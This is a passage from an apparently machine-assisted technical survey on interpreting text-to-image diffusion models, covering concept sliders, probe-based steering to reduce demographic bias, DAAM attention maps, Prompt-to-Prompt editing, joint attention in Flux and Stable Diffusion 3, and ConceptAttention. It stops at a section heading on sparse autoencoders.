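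Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained Concept Sliders on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for eight attributes, including watercolour style and rain. A language model judge detected the attribute in 17% of images when only small changes to the picture were allowed, and in 76% when the limit was looser. Much of a slider's apparent success can therefore depend on how much of the picture it is allowed to change.

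### SliderSpace

Concept Sliders need someone to name the attribute or supply examples. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, removed that requirement. Their method generates about 5,000 images from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and converts the clean estimates at each timestep into CLIP embeddings. For each of the leading PCA directions v_i of those embeddings, the method trains a rank-one slider with the loss

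L_i = 1 − cos(Δφ_i, v_i)

where Δφ_i is the change the slider causes in the CLIP embedding. Finding 64 directions took less than two hours on one data-centre graphics card.

Most of the experiments used SDXL-DMD, a distilled model trained to imitate a slower model in fewer steps (here four). Distillation tends to make pictures from the same prompt look alike. Participants judged images made with three random sliders more diverse than the distilled model's own in 72.4% of comparisons. On a broad set of captions, random sliders improved the Fréchet Inception Distance from 15.52 to 12.12, close to the 11.72 of full SDXL. The evidence for the transformer Flux Schnell consists of example pictures.

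SliderSpace finds variations that the image model can produce, but how it divides them into directions depends partly on the encoder, CLIP. When Gandikota and colleagues ran the same procedure on the diffusion model's output instead of CLIP embeddings, the sliders controlled colour and shape more than meaning. Using FaceNet, a face-recognition network, they found directions for facial appearance and age.

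*FreeSliders* (2025) creates concept sliders without training, and *SliderEdit++* (2026) improves sliders that control the strength of an edit written as an ordinary instruction.

### Weight edits and activation edits

Both sliders and steering vectors change a layer's output, but a slider's effect depends on the input. With rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the slider adds

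α · b · (a·x)

to the output for input x. Take a = (1, 0), b = (0, 2) and α = 0.5. For x = (3, 1), a·x is 3 and the shift is (0, 3). For x = (1, 1), the shift is (0, 1). For x = (0, 1) the slider does nothing, and for x = (−1, 1) it pushes the other way, by (0, −1). A steering vector of (0, 1) would add (0, 1) in all four cases.

In an image model, x differs between patches and between denoising steps, so a slider can change a face while barely changing the wall behind it, and its effect can grow or fade during generation. Asyrp's trained, image-dependent shifts fall between a slider and a fixed steering vector.

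Most of the theory relating weight edits to activation steering comes from language models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, wrote both as one formula, in which LoRA changes a layer's weight matrix and steering changes its bias. They found the same trade-off for both: a stronger edit increased the target concept up to a plateau and made the text less coherent. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, showed that small weight edits and small activation edits have nearly the same effect on an MLP layer. Once the residual stream is included, each kind of edit can produce changes that the other cannot. If a block outputs x + F(x), changing the weights of F leaves the x term as it was, whereas a linear edit after the block changes x and F(x) together.

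### Steering what the prompt leaves open

The prompt "a photo of a person" does not specify age or gender, but every generated image shows a person with an apparent age and gender. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where the model determines such details. They generated images from prompts that left these details open, labelled the images with a separate classifier, and saved the activations at every layer and timestep, averaged over image positions. For each layer and timestep, they trained a linear probe to predict the label from these activations.

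In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes after self-attention layers were more accurate than probes after cross-attention layers, and accuracy peaked near the middle of the U-Net. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that when the prompt doesn't name the attribute, cross-attention has no word for it, so the choice has to come from the starting noise. Self-attention would then spread scattered cues, such as hairstyle and lipstick, across the picture until it is consistent.

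To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers steered the layers. They scaled each probe's weight vector w to length one and added it to the activations:

H′ = H + α · w/‖w‖

They steered two to four self-attention layers, starting after the first 15 steps because the probes were less accurate before then. They edited only the prediction made with the prompt, so classifier-free guidance multiplied the effect. To reduce bias, they picked the steering direction at random for each batch of images.

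Their bias score is the distance between the mix of people in the pictures and a reference mix. If the reference is an even split of men and women, a score of 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90:10, and 0.087 to about 56:44. The table compares their method with earlier ones on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Latent Editing (Kwon's h-space method), H-Distribution, Latent Direction and DiffLens all act on the bottleneck, and DiffLens does so by editing sparse-autoencoder features.

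| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Latent Editing | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 |
| H-Distribution | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
| Latent Direction | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| Probe steering | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 |

DiffLens had lower bias and better image quality than probe steering for both gender and age, although Zaleska and colleagues describe their probe steering results as state of the art. Probe steering did better than DiffLens on race, but Latent Direction and fine-tuning had lower bias there. The advantage of probe steering is that it does fairly well on all three attributes while keeping pictures close to their prompts.

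The evidence for self-attention is stronger. Steering after self-attention lowered the gender score to 0.085, while steering after cross-attention in the same blocks left it at 0.365. The gap was also large for age (0.273 against 0.612) and smaller for race (0.298 against 0.428).

The choice of layers also mattered in SDXL, where the researchers steered "a photo of the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 best of 70 self-attention layers succeeded in 83% of images, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 succeeded in 91% but changed the pictures much more. SDXL sometimes draws Obama for this prompt without steering, so part of the 51% may not be due to steering. The researchers also showed examples from SANA, a diffusion transformer, and steered gender in Flux.

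Zaleska and colleagues argue that models handle prompts that state a gender differently from prompts that leave it open. Their probes could distinguish activations for "a photo of a woman" from those for an open prompt that happened to produce a woman, with 71% accuracy. This is weak support, because the prompts themselves differ and cross-attention carries their wording into the activations. Steering worked almost equally well with probes trained on either kind of prompt. The gender score of 0.087 in the table matches the result for probes trained on prompts that stated the gender.

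Different details also become readable at different steps. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to read Stable Diffusion 3.5's activations and answer questions about the final picture. Between steps 6 and 21 of 28, its accuracy on details not stated in the prompt rose little for layout, lighting and viewpoint, but a lot for textures, clothing, hair and colours. Low accuracy at an early step could mean either that the information is absent or that the language model cannot extract it.

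### What does a working slider reveal about the model?

A slider trained on text shows that a low-rank weight change can reproduce much of the difference between the model's responses to "old person" and "young person". It does not show that the model stores age along one direction, because training can spread the slider over many layers. A slider also need not correspond to anything the model had already learned. When a slider is trained on image pairs, such as those showing facial changes taken from StyleGAN, the images supply the contrast, and training may create the control rather than find it in the model.

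A slider that fails is equally hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues trained two lighting sliders on Flux with the same architecture, images and number of updates, but different training targets. The slider with a text-based target changed the lighting in the right order in 9.6% of cases, compared with 99.8% for the slider with a brightness measurement as its target. The second result shows that Flux could vary the lighting, so the first slider failed because of its training target.

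Probe-derived vectors are more direct evidence than sliders because they come from the activations of an unmodified model. Sliders can still be informative when applied to models they were not trained on. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) applied SDXL sliders to four distilled versions of SDXL without retraining the sliders. The age slider changed the CLIP score by 20.4% in SDXL and by 17.8% to 27.1% in the distilled models. They conclude that distillation preserves the model's representation of concepts. But the distilled models are modified copies of SDXL, so the result does not show that separately trained models represent age in the same way.

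## Can attention maps show which word shaped which part of an image?

An attention map shows how strongly each position in an image draws on one word of the prompt. In U-Net models such as Stable Diffusion, these maps are fairly good at locating the object that a word names. They are weaker evidence that the word caused what appears there. A word can have a high attention weight but little effect on the image, and the text encoder mixes information between words before the image model receives them.

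Attention maps are the weights M = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) that cross-attention layers use to average the prompt tokens' values V. M_ij is the weight of token j at image position i, and the weights at each position add to 1. Each layer has several heads, which run this operation in parallel with separate query, key and value matrices. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 cross-attention heads, so a 50-step run produces 6,400 maps for every token in the prompt.

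### DAAM: one map per word

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined these maps into a single heat map for each word. They first considered two standard attribution methods. Computing gradients would have needed a backward pass for every pixel at every denoising step, and small changes to the input altered the whole picture. Their own method, diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), has four steps:

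1. Save the word's weight at every image position, for every head, layer and denoising step.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image, because deeper layers work on coarser grids.
3. Add the enlarged maps together to get a total D(x, y) for each pixel.
4. Keep the pixels where D(x, y) ≥ τ · max D, for a threshold τ between 0 and 1.

If the total for "monkey" peaks at 50 and τ is 0.4, the mask covers every pixel with a total of at least 20. A comma whose total peaks at only 2 also gets a mask, which covers every pixel with a total of at least 0.8. The mask shows where a word's weight is concentrated, but not how much weight the word received.

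Tang and colleagues tested the masks on 100 images that Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated from ordinary captions. They outlined the object for each countable noun by hand and measured intersection over union (IoU), the area that the mask and the object share divided by the total area they cover. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the IoU is 80/120, or about 67%.

| Method | IoU on 80 common categories | IoU on all nouns |
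|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former (trained on those categories) | 84.0 | 32.5 |
| CLIPSeg (trained to outline what a text names) | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 |
| STEGO (trained without labels) | 35.8 | 53.6 |
| Marking the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 |

DAAM did well for a method not trained for segmentation, though it had an advantage over STEGO because it used the prompt. Its score on all nouns was almost as high (58.3) when the researchers shuffled nouns between captions to produce unlikely scenes.

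People can't outline "running" or "blue" in the same way, so for other parts of speech the researchers asked people to rate the maps from bad to excellent. Fifty raters judged 2,800 pairs of words and prompts. Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good", while those for numerals and adverbs scored nearer to "fair". These ratings measure how plausible a map looks, and Tang and colleagues concede that a map for "quickly" might explain "running" equally well.

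They then compared the maps of grammatically linked words in 1,000 prompts. On average, 76% of an object's map lay inside its verb's map, but only 46% of the verb's map lay inside the object's. More surprisingly, 78% of a noun's map lay inside its adjective's map, so the map for a car's colour might extend beyond the car. Overall overlap, measured by intersection over union (IoU), was less informative because it averaged 47.5 for unrelated words, higher than the 43.4 for linked words.

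Similar nouns tend to blend together. Given "a giraffe and a zebra", the model often draws only one animal. In 1,000 prompts of this form, both objects appeared 52% of the time when the nouns belonged to the same category and 61% of the time when they did not. The two words' maps had an average overlap (IoU) of 46.7 for similar nouns and 22.9 for dissimilar ones. When the overlap was at least 60%, the model drew both objects in at most 36% of cases. The overlap may be a result of the failure rather than its cause, because if the picture contains only one animal, both words' maps have to fall on it.

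### Prompt-to-Prompt: changing the maps

Two months before DAAM, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, intervened directly on the maps in Imagen, a Google image generator. Changing one word of a prompt usually changes the entire composition, even with the same starting noise. Their method runs the sampler on the original and edited prompts side by side. At each step, it copies the maps M from the original run into the edited run but keeps the edited prompt's values V.

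This method could turn a lemon cake into other kinds of cake with the same shape and position. Copying only the map for "butterfly" kept the butterfly while the object beneath it changed. Copying the maps at every step can constrain the picture too much, and in one case it produced a bicycle when the researchers had asked for a car. They therefore usually copied the maps only during the early steps, when the composition takes shape.

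A second operation multiplies one word's map by a number c between −2 and 2. Suppose "fluffy" in the prompt "a fluffy red ball" has a weight of 0.1 at one image position. With c = 2, the word contributes 0.2 times its value vector there, and the ball becomes fluffier.

These edits are causal evidence that the maps help determine where things appear, although Hertz and colleagues present example pictures rather than a success rate. The edits support DAAM only indirectly, because Prompt-to-Prompt keeps the maps of each head and step separate, and its success doesn't imply that summing them, as DAAM does, gives a good explanation.

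Self-attention maps carry layout too. In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) copied the self-attention maps of layers 4 to 14 instead of the cross-attention maps. This preserved the picture's structure and let the edit succeed. Copying the cross-attention maps at all layers often blocked the edit; for example, a dog turned only partly into a rabbit.

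### High weight, small effect

At image position i, token j contributes M_ij · v_j, where M_ij is the attention weight and v_j is the token's value vector. DAAM, however, plots only M_ij. A token with weight 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a token with weight 0.05 and a value vector of length 4 contributes one of length 0.2, more than twice as long.

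In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the text encoder puts a start token before the prompt and repeats an end token after it to fill the remaining positions. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* that the start token receives more than 0.9 of the attention weight. This token cannot carry the prompt's meaning, because the encoder works from left to right and the start token comes before every word.

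The end tokens can draw on the whole prompt. Yi and colleagues took 3,000 pairs of prompts, kept the words of one and replaced its end tokens with those of the other. They then repeated the experiment, changing only the keys, which affect the attention maps, or only the values, which do not. A separate model answered questions about whether each picture matched each prompt, and a perfect score was 1.

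| What came from the other prompt's end tokens | Match with the prompt that supplied the words | Match with the prompt that supplied the end tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Values only | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Keys and values | 0.33 | 0.44 |

With both replaced, the picture matched the end tokens better than the words. Most of the change came from the values, which an attention map doesn't include. In one example, the map for "chair" took the shape of a different object described by the end tokens, and no chair appeared. A DAAM map would wrongly attribute that object to the word "chair".

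This result is compatible with Prompt-to-Prompt if an attention map shows where in the image a token's values go and the values determine what they add there. In that case, the map alone doesn't show what a word contributed to that part of the image.

The end tokens' influence may not extend to every model. *Padding Tone* (2025) examined padding, the filler that brings a prompt up to a fixed length. Replacing the padding with filler from an empty prompt hardly changed the images from Stable Diffusion 2 or SDXL. In LLaMA-UNet, whose developers trained the text encoder along with the image model, padding alone reproduced the original images better than the words alone did. The comparison with Yi's result is inexact because this experiment treated the end token as a special case.

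A token that receives a lot of attention can also affect an image without affecting how well it matches the prompt. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, suppressed the token with the most attention at each step in Stable Diffusion 3, and checked the result in SDXL. The images matched their prompts as well as before, but they changed about six times as much as when the researchers suppressed a random token.

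### Mixed words

Text encoders also mix information between neighbouring words. Liu, Wang and colleagues generated images from prompts such as "an orange car" and trained a classifier to identify the colour, out of ten, from a single word's attention map. The classifier recognised orange 93% of the time from the map for the colour word. It still recognised orange 80% of the time from the map for "car", along with white 54% of the time, but yellow only 16%. It recognised orange 0% of the time and white 28% from the map for "a", which comes before the colour.

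This mixing complicates one of DAAM's findings. Tang and colleagues generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then changed "rusty" to "wooden" while holding all the cross-attention maps fixed. The shed turned wooden too. They attributed this to the adjective's broad map, which covers the shed as well as the shovel. But "shed" comes later in the prompt, so its encoding may also contain information from "wooden". The change could have reached the background through "shed" instead, and the adjective's map can't rule this out.

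A more direct test changes a token's encoding and compares the resulting images. *Follow the Flow* (2025) does this for individual words by keeping the encodings of chosen tokens and replacing all others with padding. This requires generating extra images, but unlike DAAM, it measures how changing the encodings affects the image.

### Disagreement between steps

DAAM weights all denoising steps equally when it adds up attention. In *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how cross-attention changed over 25 steps in Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 1,000 captions, and found that it settled within 5 to 10 steps. Replacing the prompt with an empty one after step 10 barely affected the image, whereas leaving the prompt out until step 10 severely damaged it. So 15 of the 25 steps in a full-run average would come from a period when the text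 has almost no influence.

Yi and colleagues found similar results with 50 steps. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, images made without the prompt for the last 30 steps had a similarity of 0.97 to the originals, where 1 is identical. In PixArt-Alpha, a diffusion transformer with cross-attention, the similarity was 0.74, so the prompt matters for longer in some models.

Yet Tang and colleagues found that every step improved DAAM's segmentation score. Late maps can trace an object because it is already visible, even if the word no longer affects it. Good segmentation is therefore evidence that the maps locate objects, but little evidence that they measure a word's influence.

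### What individual heads respond to

Summing attention over the heads also hides differences between them. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) matched the 128 heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 34 concepts, such as animals, materials and colours, each with ten example words. While the model generated 2,100 images, they computed each head's attention to one word per concept at every step and gave that head's point to the concept with the highest average weight. A concept's points across all the heads form its head relevance vector.

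To test these vectors, they multiplied the heads' maps by −2, one head at a time. A copper object lost its copper look after they had changed 11 heads when they started with those most relevant to materials, but only after 71 when they started with the least relevant. In SDXL, which has about 1,300 heads, a sofa disappeared after 211 heads when the most relevant came first and after 711 when the least relevant did. Average scores for nine concepts showed the same pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The associations were also stable across timesteps. Multiplying by −2 reverses and doubles a head's contribution, so it is a harsher test than switching the head off. The scoring also gives every head a best concept from the list, even if none fits well.

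The vectors helped with words that have two meanings. For a prompt in which "lavender" meant a colour, the researchers strengthened the colour heads and weakened the plant heads for that word. Across ten such prompts, human judges saw the wrong meaning in 15.9% of images, down from 63.0%.

The same group applied the vectors to DAAM in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026). On 100 pictures of animals, the 30 heads most relevant to animals gave an IoU of 77.7%, compared with 75.4% for all heads and 61.7% for the 30 least relevant. The gain over DAAM is fragile, because 20 or 40 heads scored below DAAM at the same threshold, and the researchers chose 30 using the same pictures.

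Their example of a failed prompt is more persuasive. Given a prompt for a mouse and other office objects on a desk, the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. For the word "mouse", the attention heads associated with animals highlighted only the animal, and those associated with electronics highlighted only the device. DAAM highlighted both, so it did not show that different heads had responded to different meanings.

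### Current uses

DAAM remains a common baseline, but newer work often extends it or uses the maps for narrower purposes. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) displays the maps step by step, so users can see two words compete for the same area. *BiasMap* (2025) looks for social biases with OVAM, a related method that can map words absent from the prompt. *Divide-and-Denoise* (2026) uses averaged maps to combine several diffusion models, and *Diffusion Probe* (2026) predicts the quality of the finished image from early maps. Doubts about faithfulness matter less for prediction, because a map only has to correlate with the result.

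Most of the evidence above comes from U-Nets. In joint-attention transformers such as Flux, the text tokens change along with the image, which has led to separate methods such as ConceptAttention. In these models too, attention weights don't always reflect effects on the image. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that the heads with the most attention to the prompt's words have no causal effect on the image.

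## What happens to attention maps when text and image share one attention layer?

In Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, text and image tokens share one attention operation instead of interacting through cross-attention layers. Attention maps from these models still locate objects well, but they can't be interpreted the same way as maps from a U-Net, because each image token divides its attention between text and image tokens, and each word's representation changes from layer to layer. ConceptAttention, a newer method, outlines objects more accurately than DAAM, but its evaluation measured only how well it locates objects.

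### Joint attention

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) presented the MM-DiT, the joint-attention transformer used in Stable Diffusion 3. Each block has a text stream and an image stream with separate weights. Both streams compute queries, keys and values, and the block joins them end to end before running a single attention operation:

Q = [Q_text, Q_image], K = [K_text, K_image], V = [V_text, V_image]

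O = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

The block then splits O into a text part and an image part and adds each to its own stream. As *Generative Models* describes, this updates the text tokens throughout the network, whereas a U-Net's cross-attention layers all read the same encoding of the prompt. *Images Talk Back* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that the text stream restarts from the original encoding at every denoising step, so the changes build up over layers but not over steps.

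Flux has 57 blocks. The first 19 are double-stream blocks, which have separate weights for text and image. The other 38 are single-stream blocks, which process the joined text and image sequence with one set of weights. Sharing the weights cuts a block from 340 million parameters to 141 million, according to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). *Token Pruning for In-Context Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports the same layout for Flux.1 Kontext, the image-editing version. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has 24 blocks, all double-stream.

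Joint attention combines the functions of a U-Net's self-attention and cross-attention, and also lets text tokens attend to the image. Papers use inconsistent names for the directions of attention between text and image. In *Seg4Diff* (2025), "image-to-text" attention means that image tokens attend to the text, while Yang and colleagues use the same phrase for the opposite direction, in which information moves from the image into the text.

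### Words compete with image tokens

Suppose an image patch has attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the three words of a prompt. In cross-attention, the softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In joint attention, the softmax also includes the patch's scores for image tokens. If there are four image tokens, each with a score of 2, the softmax denominator grows from 11.1 to 40.7, and the words' weights fall to 0.18, 0.07 and 0.02. The image tokens get the remaining 0.73. A map that rescales the word weights to add up to 1 would show 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 again, so readers couldn't tell from it that only 27% of the patch's attention went to the text.

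The number of image tokens depends on the resolution. For a 1024 × 1024 image, Flux has 4,096 image tokens and 512 text tokens (Lv, Pan and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*). At 512 × 512, it has 1,024 image tokens and the same 512 text tokens (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026, *DifFRACT*). If all attention scores were equal, the text would get 11% of an image patch's attention at the larger size and 33% at the smaller one. Raw attention weights from different resolutions are therefore not comparable.

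Lv and colleagues argue that this dilution is one reason Flux omits or misplaces objects. To counter it, they multiply the text scores by a factor γ greater than 1 during the early steps. In the example above, γ = 1.5 would raise the text's share from 27% to 46%, with most of the increase going to the highest-scoring word. On T2I-CompBench, which measures how well images match complex prompts, the method improved Flux's score for spatial relationships by 16.4% and for shapes by 5.9%. The researchers also fine-tuned the model with LoRA to suppress artefacts, so the attention change may not account for the whole gain.

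*Seg4Diff* seems to contradict them, since it reports that image tokens in Stable Diffusion 3 give text a disproportionately large share of their attention, but the comparisons use different baselines. Text gets less attention than in cross-attention, where image tokens attend only to text, yet more than its small number of tokens would predict.

### Words absorb the picture

The changing text stream is a bigger problem for a DAAM-style map, which adds up a word's weights over all layers. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) trained probes to recover properties of the prompt's words from the text tokens at each layer of Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, and found that accuracy fell with depth. The paper attributes this to training, which only penalises errors in the image and so doesn't force the text tokens to keep the prompt's meaning.

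Text tokens also pick up information about the image. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) generated Flux images from prompts that named two objects and recorded which objects appeared. They trained linear probes on the key vectors of each object's word to predict whether the object would be present. Probe accuracy was close to chance in early layers. In the middle layers the best attention head reached 91.0%, and 300 of the model's 1,368 heads exceeded 80%. The word's identity is already available in the early layers, so the low accuracy there suggests that the probes had not simply learned which objects Flux tends to omit.

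At a middle layer, a patch's attention weight on "book" is therefore partly a weight on information about the picture. Adding it to the first-layer weights combines two different quantities.

### ConceptAttention

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, made use of the text stream's ability to read the image. Their method adds extra tokens to the model, one for each concept a researcher wants to find, and needs no training:

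1. Choose single-token concepts, such as "cat" and "sky", and encode them with the model's text encoder. They need not appear in the prompt.
2. At each double-stream block, compute queries, keys and values for the concept tokens with the text stream's own weights.
3. Let the concept tokens read the image patches and each other, which gives o_c = softmax(q_c·k_xcᵀ)·v_xc, where k_xc and v_xc join the keys and values of patches and concepts. The image and prompt tokens ignore the concept tokens, so the picture does not change.
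4. Pass the result through the rest of the text stream's layers to get the concept tokens for the next block.
5. Compare each patch's attention output o_x with each concept's output o_c, using softmax(o_x·o_cᵀ), and average the resulting maps over blocks.

Suppose a patch's output is (1, 2), and the outputs for "cat" and "sky" are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The patch's dot products with them are 3 and 1, which the softmax converts to scores of 0.88 for "cat" and 0.12 for "sky". The scores add up to 1 even if the patch shows neither concept. The researchers therefore included general concepts such as "background" and "grass".

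Helbling and colleagues tested the method on real photographs. They added noise up to the middle of the schedule, ran Flux Schnell, and averaged the maps from the last ten double-stream blocks. The table shows mean IoU on ImageNet-Segmentation and PascalVOC. ImageNet-Segmentation has 4,276 images with one main object each, and PascalVOC has 930 images in the single-class set and 1,449 in the multi-class set.

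| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| DINO attention | DINO (trained on images without labels) | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| TransInterp | CLIP | 62.0 | 57.1 | – |
| Attention weights | Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |

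The lead over DINO is small on ImageNet-Segmentation and large on PascalVOC. The comparison with DAAM changes both the method and the model, so the comparison within Flux is more informative. In Flux, using attention outputs instead of weights raised the score from 59.9 to 71.0. The score fell to 62.0 when concepts could attend only to the image and not to each other.

Part of ConceptAttention's advantage over the Flux baseline may come from a weak baseline. The baseline uses attention weights from words to image patches, which make poor maps. Shin and colleagues explain that each word's attention is divided among all the patches, so each patch of a large object gets little. With attention from patches to words, many patches can give the same word a high weight. Shin and colleagues and *Seg4Diff* both got better masks this way.

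Other researchers have since adopted the method. *MMDiff* (2026) uses the concept tokens to extract spatial maps for dense prediction, and *Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* develops concept maps for video, including maps for words that describe motion.

### Which layers link words to regions?

Shin and colleagues compared the maps from each block with masks from a segmentation model, Grounded SAM2, on 100 prompts. Maps from larger models covered the right places but were noisier, and the earliest and latest blocks were the noisiest in every model. The researchers kept the five best blocks for each model and smoothed their maps.

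*Seg4Diff* found that layer 9 best matched words to regions in Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, and that layers 12 and 17 behaved similarly in Flux. Unrefined attention weights from the best layer of Stable Diffusion 3 scored a mean IoU of 89.2 on a 20-class version of PascalVOC. Flux scored 83.1, about the same as the 82.9 of iSeg, which refines maps from Stable Diffusion 1.5. These scores exclude the background, so they are not comparable with ConceptAttention's. They do show that researchers can still use attention weights to locate objects well if they choose the right layer and direction.

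Different heads map the same word to different parts of an object. For the word "bear", one head's map covered the ears and another's covered the legs. When the whole prompt consisted of padding, the maps of individual padding tokens still covered coherent objects or parts, so a token can have a cleanly outlined map without carrying any meaning from the prompt.

### Does copying attention still preserve the layout?

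Prompt-to-Prompt edited images from U-Net models by copying cross-attention maps from the original run into a run with a new prompt. *QK-Edit* (2026) shows that applying this technique directly to Flux gives poor results. Copying the whole joint attention map also causes errors, because it includes the attention weights between text tokens. Shin and colleagues found that these weights, calculated for the old prompt, combine the new prompt's values incorrectly. The errors grow when the prompts differ a lot.

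Both papers arrive at the same solution, which is to copy only the image tokens' queries and keys:

Q ← [Q_text(new), Q_image(old)], K ← [K_text(new), K_image(old)]

The values and all text vectors come from the new run. As with Prompt-to-Prompt, the copying happens early, during the first 20% of steps in Shin's method and the first 30% in *QK-Edit* for images. Because the method leaves the text vectors intact, it does not need to match words between the prompts, whereas Prompt-to-Prompt does.

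Shin and colleagues tested this on 60 pairs of prompts. They measured change from the original image with LPIPS, where lower means more similar, and the match with the new prompt with a CLIP score. On Flux.1-dev, generating a new image from the same noise gave an LPIPS of 0.579 and a CLIP score of 0.359. Switching prompts after 20% of the steps gave 0.251 and 0.311, so it preserved the picture but often missed the edit. Copying queries and keys fell in between, at 0.369 and 0.339. On PIE-Bench, a benchmark for editing real images, *QK-Edit* scored slightly higher than the strongest competitor, RF-Solver, with a structural similarity of 0.776 against 0.769 and a text match of 0.264 against 0.257.

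Shin and colleagues got nearly identical pictures when they copied only the attention weights between image tokens. The layout therefore seems to depend mainly on this part of the map, which fits the earlier finding that copying self-attention worked better than copying cross-attention in Stable Diffusion. Their method still uses word maps as masks to confine an edit to one region.

### Feedback from image to text

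*QK-Edit* also set parts of Flux's joint attention map to zero. Removing the attention from image tokens to text tokens kept Flux from producing a proper image, but removing the attention from text tokens to image tokens hardly changed the result. The paper supports both findings only with example images.

Yang and colleagues found that the information text tokens receive from the image affects whether a picture fulfils its prompt. They collected 400 pairs of runs from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Flux in which the same prompt succeeded with one random seed and failed with another. They then took what the text tokens had received from the image in one run and inserted it into the other. Transfers from successful runs fixed some failures, and transfers in the other direction made some successful runs fail. Random vectors of the same size rarely changed the outcome. Transferring the information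 in only the first 8 of 40 steps was enough for about two-thirds of the fixes.

These results are compatible with the *QK-Edit* examples, because a picture can look normal and still lack an object. Yang and colleagues conclude that the feedback tends to preserve whatever the image already contains, including mistakes. If an early image shows an apple but no orange, the text tokens absorb that incomplete scene and pass it back to the image.

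To weaken the feedback, they made a second prediction with stronger feedback and extrapolated away from it, as classifier-free guidance does with the unprompted prediction. Without classifier-free guidance, this raised Flux's score on GenEval, which checks objects, counts, colours and positions, from 0.360 to 0.628. Other guidance methods unrelated to feedback reached up to 0.555, so much of the gain may come from guidance in general. More specific evidence about feedback comes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where all twelve settings that suppressed feedback improved the score and all twelve that strengthened it lowered the score.

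Baek and colleagues took the average key vector for objects missing from the image, subtracted the average for objects that appeared, and added the difference to the key of each object's word during early steps. This moves the word's key towards those of missing objects, yet it made objects more likely to appear. Flux's score rose from 0.81 to 0.92 with two objects in the prompt, and from 0.18 to 0.40 with six. One possible reason is that every object is missing at the start of generation, so keys like those of missing objects may be what normally lead the model to draw something.

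### Causal tests of the maps

The best causal evidence for a word map in these models comes from *Seg4Diff*. It blurred the attention weights from image patches to text, giving neighbouring words similar weights while keeping the text's total share the same. In the earlier example, weights of 0.18, 0.07 and 0.02 would become roughly 0.09 each. Blurring layer 9 of Stable Diffusion 3 produced images unrelated to the prompt, while blurring other layers mostly caused minor damage. The choice of word therefore mattered most in the layer with the best maps.

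This is evidence that the layer matters, but it does not confirm the map of any particular word, because the blur affects all words at once. Early layers can still matter even when the middle layers produce good maps. When *TexTailor* (2026) removed the text's influence from different blocks of Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the damage was greatest in roughly the first 20 blocks.

Helbling and colleagues evaluated ConceptAttention only through segmentation. The concept tokens cannot affect the image, so changing them would not test whether the maps identify what causes its content. The method also works on photographs that Flux did not generate and on concepts absent from the prompt, so its maps show what the model can recognise in a picture, not why the picture looks as it does. A causal test would have to take the patches that a "cat" map highlights, shift their outputs along the direction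 of the "cat" output, and check whether the cat changes while the rest of the picture stays the same.

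## What do sparse autoencoders find in U-Net image models?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on U-Nets find features for objects, parts of objects, textures, styles and positions in the frame. Adding or removing some of these features changes the picture in the expected way. The main technical problem is that a denoiser runs the same layer at every step, and a feature found at one noise level may not have the same meaning or effect at another.

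### Choices before training

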